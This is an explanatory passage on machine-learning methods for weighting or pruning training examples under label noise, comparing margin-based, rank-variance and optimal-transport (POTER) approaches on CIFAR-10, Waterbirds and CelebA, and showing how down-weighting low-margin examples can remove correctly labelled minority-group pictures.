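Adversarial training raises the weight of low margins even more directly. An attacker can make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels slightly, so engineers train the network on pictures altered in this way. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, measure how vulnerable a picture is by its probabilistic margin, m, which is the probability of the labelled class minus the highest probability of any other class. Before normalisation, the weight is

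w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(m − β))).

Here γ sets the slope and β shifts the curve. With β = 0, this is the sigmoid term of HMW with the sign of the margin reversed. The largest weights go to pictures with negative margins, which the network already misclassifies under attack. If the bird's logits came from an attacked picture, m would be 0.73 with the right label and −0.73 with the wrong one. Under two published settings, the wrong label would get 4.3 times the weight of the right one (γ = 2, β = 0) or about 200,000 times the weight (γ = 10, β = −0.5).

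Wang and colleagues used the original CIFAR-10 labels, which are nearly all correct. They kept equal weights for the first 74 epochs because early margins are unreliable. Adding the weights to TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, raised accuracy against a strong combination of attacks from 48.1% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 84.0% to 81.8%.

Both these methods and margin-based down-weighting treat a low margin as a sign that the network has not learned the label. They differ in whether they assume the label is correct. Focal loss assumes that it is, which is the wrong assumption for scraped data, while HMW assumes that it is probably wrong, which is the wrong assumption for carefully checked data.

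### Avoiding both extremes

Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, measured the harm from each assumption by training on only a quarter of CIFAR-10. One rule kept the examples with the highest AUM, and another kept those with the highest EL2N. In the noisiest setting, they changed the labels of the 25% of images with the largest gradients, so the wrong labels fell on hard images.

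Their own rule uses three small networks, each trained briefly. Each network ranks all the examples by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. An example with average rank r scores r(1 − r), which is low for examples that are very easy or very hard for all three networks. A mislabelled example is hard for all three, so it might have ranks of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 and a score of 0.04. A hard clean example might have ranks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, and so a score of 0.24, because small differences between the networks change how they classify it.

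| Quarter kept | No added noise | Uniform noise, 10% | Noise on hard images, 25% | Wrong labels among kept images (25% noise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.8 | 81.8 | 74.7 | 25% |
| Highest AUM | 80.6 | 82.9 | 79.7 | 0.1% |
| Highest EL2N | 83.6 | 27.5 | 9.4 | 87% |
| Highest r(1 − r) | 86.4 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 4% |

The quarter of the data with the highest AUM contained almost no wrong labels, but training on it gave accuracy 6.2 points lower than the r(1 − r) rule, which kept more wrong labels. Without added noise, accuracy was 7.2 points lower than with a random quarter, because the pictures with the highest margins are easy and add little to one another. Keeping the hardest examples was much worse when some labels were wrong. Margin-based methods usually keep far more than a quarter of the data, so they should lose less accuracy.

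The r(1 − r) rule does not always do better than choosing examples with high AUM. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10N, the high-AUM quarter gave 76.9% and the r(1 − r) quarter 66.8%. Perhaps the networks disagreed about many pictures that annotators had also found confusing. On Food-101, where many dishes look alike, the high-AUM quarter was again worse than a random one, by 4.9 points.

### Wrong labels in minority groups

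Hard clean examples often belong to a recognisable group. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of pictures of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network can classify most of these pictures by the background alone. After ordinary training, average accuracy was 97.3%, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 62.6%.

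The usual remedies raise the weight of examples or groups with high losses, so they also raise the weight of wrong labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, propose a method called POTER that uses neither losses nor margins:

1. Compute the features of every picture with a network pretrained on ImageNet.
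2. Build a reference set from validation pictures with known classes and backgrounds. For Waterbirds, it contains 599 pictures from the two minority groups.
3. Within each labelled class, find the cheapest way to move the training examples' total weight onto the reference pictures, where the cost is the squared distance between features. This is an optimal transport problem.
4. For each training example, compute f, the rate at which the total cost would rise if the example had more weight.
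5. Weight each example in proportion to e^(−f/τ), where τ is a strength parameter, and give both classes the same total weight. Then train the classifier once.

A waterbird on land is close to the reference pictures for its class and gets a high weight. A typical waterbird on water gets a lower weight, and so should a landbird labelled "waterbird". With the original labels, the average weights were 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land, where 1 is the overall average.

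Jo and colleagues then flipped labels only in the minority groups. They compared POTER with KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by a vote among similar pictures and retrains the last layer. They also used CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the minority group is 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces. The table shows the percentage accuracy on the worst group.

| Minority labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
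|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 88.1 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 79.4 | 76.9 | 73.3 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.6 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 84.8 |

At 60%, only about 144 of the 4,795 labels in Waterbirds are wrong, an overall noise rate of 3%. A low overall noise rate is therefore a poor predictor of how a small group will fare.

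This kind of noise suits POTER. A landbird on water that is labelled "waterbird" differs from the reference waterbirds on land in both bird and background, so POTER can easily down-weight it. Symmetric noise also mislabels landbirds on land, which have the same background as the reference waterbirds. For the symmetric-noise test, Jo and colleagues used a reference set with equal numbers of both backgrounds, so a user would need some idea of the noise to choose between the two reference sets. With 30% symmetric noise on Waterbirds, POTER reached 85.3% accuracy on the worst group, KNN-RAD reached 68.9%, and Group DRO, which raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, reached 52.2%.

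POTER also depends on a validation set with class labels. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 pictures, a quarter as many as the training set. A smaller reference set may be enough, since about 60 pictures gave 89.8% accuracy with the original training labels, compared with 90.9% for all 599. Flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered accuracy to 82.5%. A version without background labels reached 89.3%, but in this validation set each type of bird appears about equally often on land and water. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from the validation set.

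### What margin-based weights do to small groups

Jo and colleagues did not test any method that lowers the weight of low margins, but the group sizes in Waterbirds show what could go wrong. Suppose that 5% of the labels are flipped at random, and that early in training the network relies entirely on the background. A picture then has a negative margin if its label does not match its background:

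| Pictures | Number | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Majority groups, correct label | 4,327 | Positive |
| Majority groups, wrong label | 228 | Negative |
| Minority groups, correct label | 228 | Negative |
| Minority groups, wrong label | 12 | Positive |

Removing every example with a negative margin lowers the noise rate from 5% to 0.3%. It also removes every correctly labelled minority picture and keeps the 12 mislabelled ones, so all the remaining pictures support classifying birds by their background. A real network also learns something about the birds themselves, so the damage should be smaller, but the removal would still make the network rely more on the background.

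MARVEL removes pictures permanently, so a minority picture could not return even if the network later learned to recognise the bird. LANE spares pictures with moderately negative margins, which helps minority pictures only if their margins are less negative than those of mislabelled ones. Confidence Tracking could restore some minority pictures if the network's confidence in the right bird rises early enough.

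Average accuracy can hide the damage. In a test set with the same proportions as the training set, the minority groups would make up 5% of the examples, so a fall of 40 points in their accuracy would lower the average by only two points. Better detection of wrong labels in the majority groups could easily offset that. Users who care about small groups therefore need to measure accuracy on each group separately, using labels they trust. If they do not know the groups, they can check a sample of the low-weight examples by hand. In the Waterbirds calculation, half of the removed pictures would have correct labels, and all of those would show a bird on the less common background.
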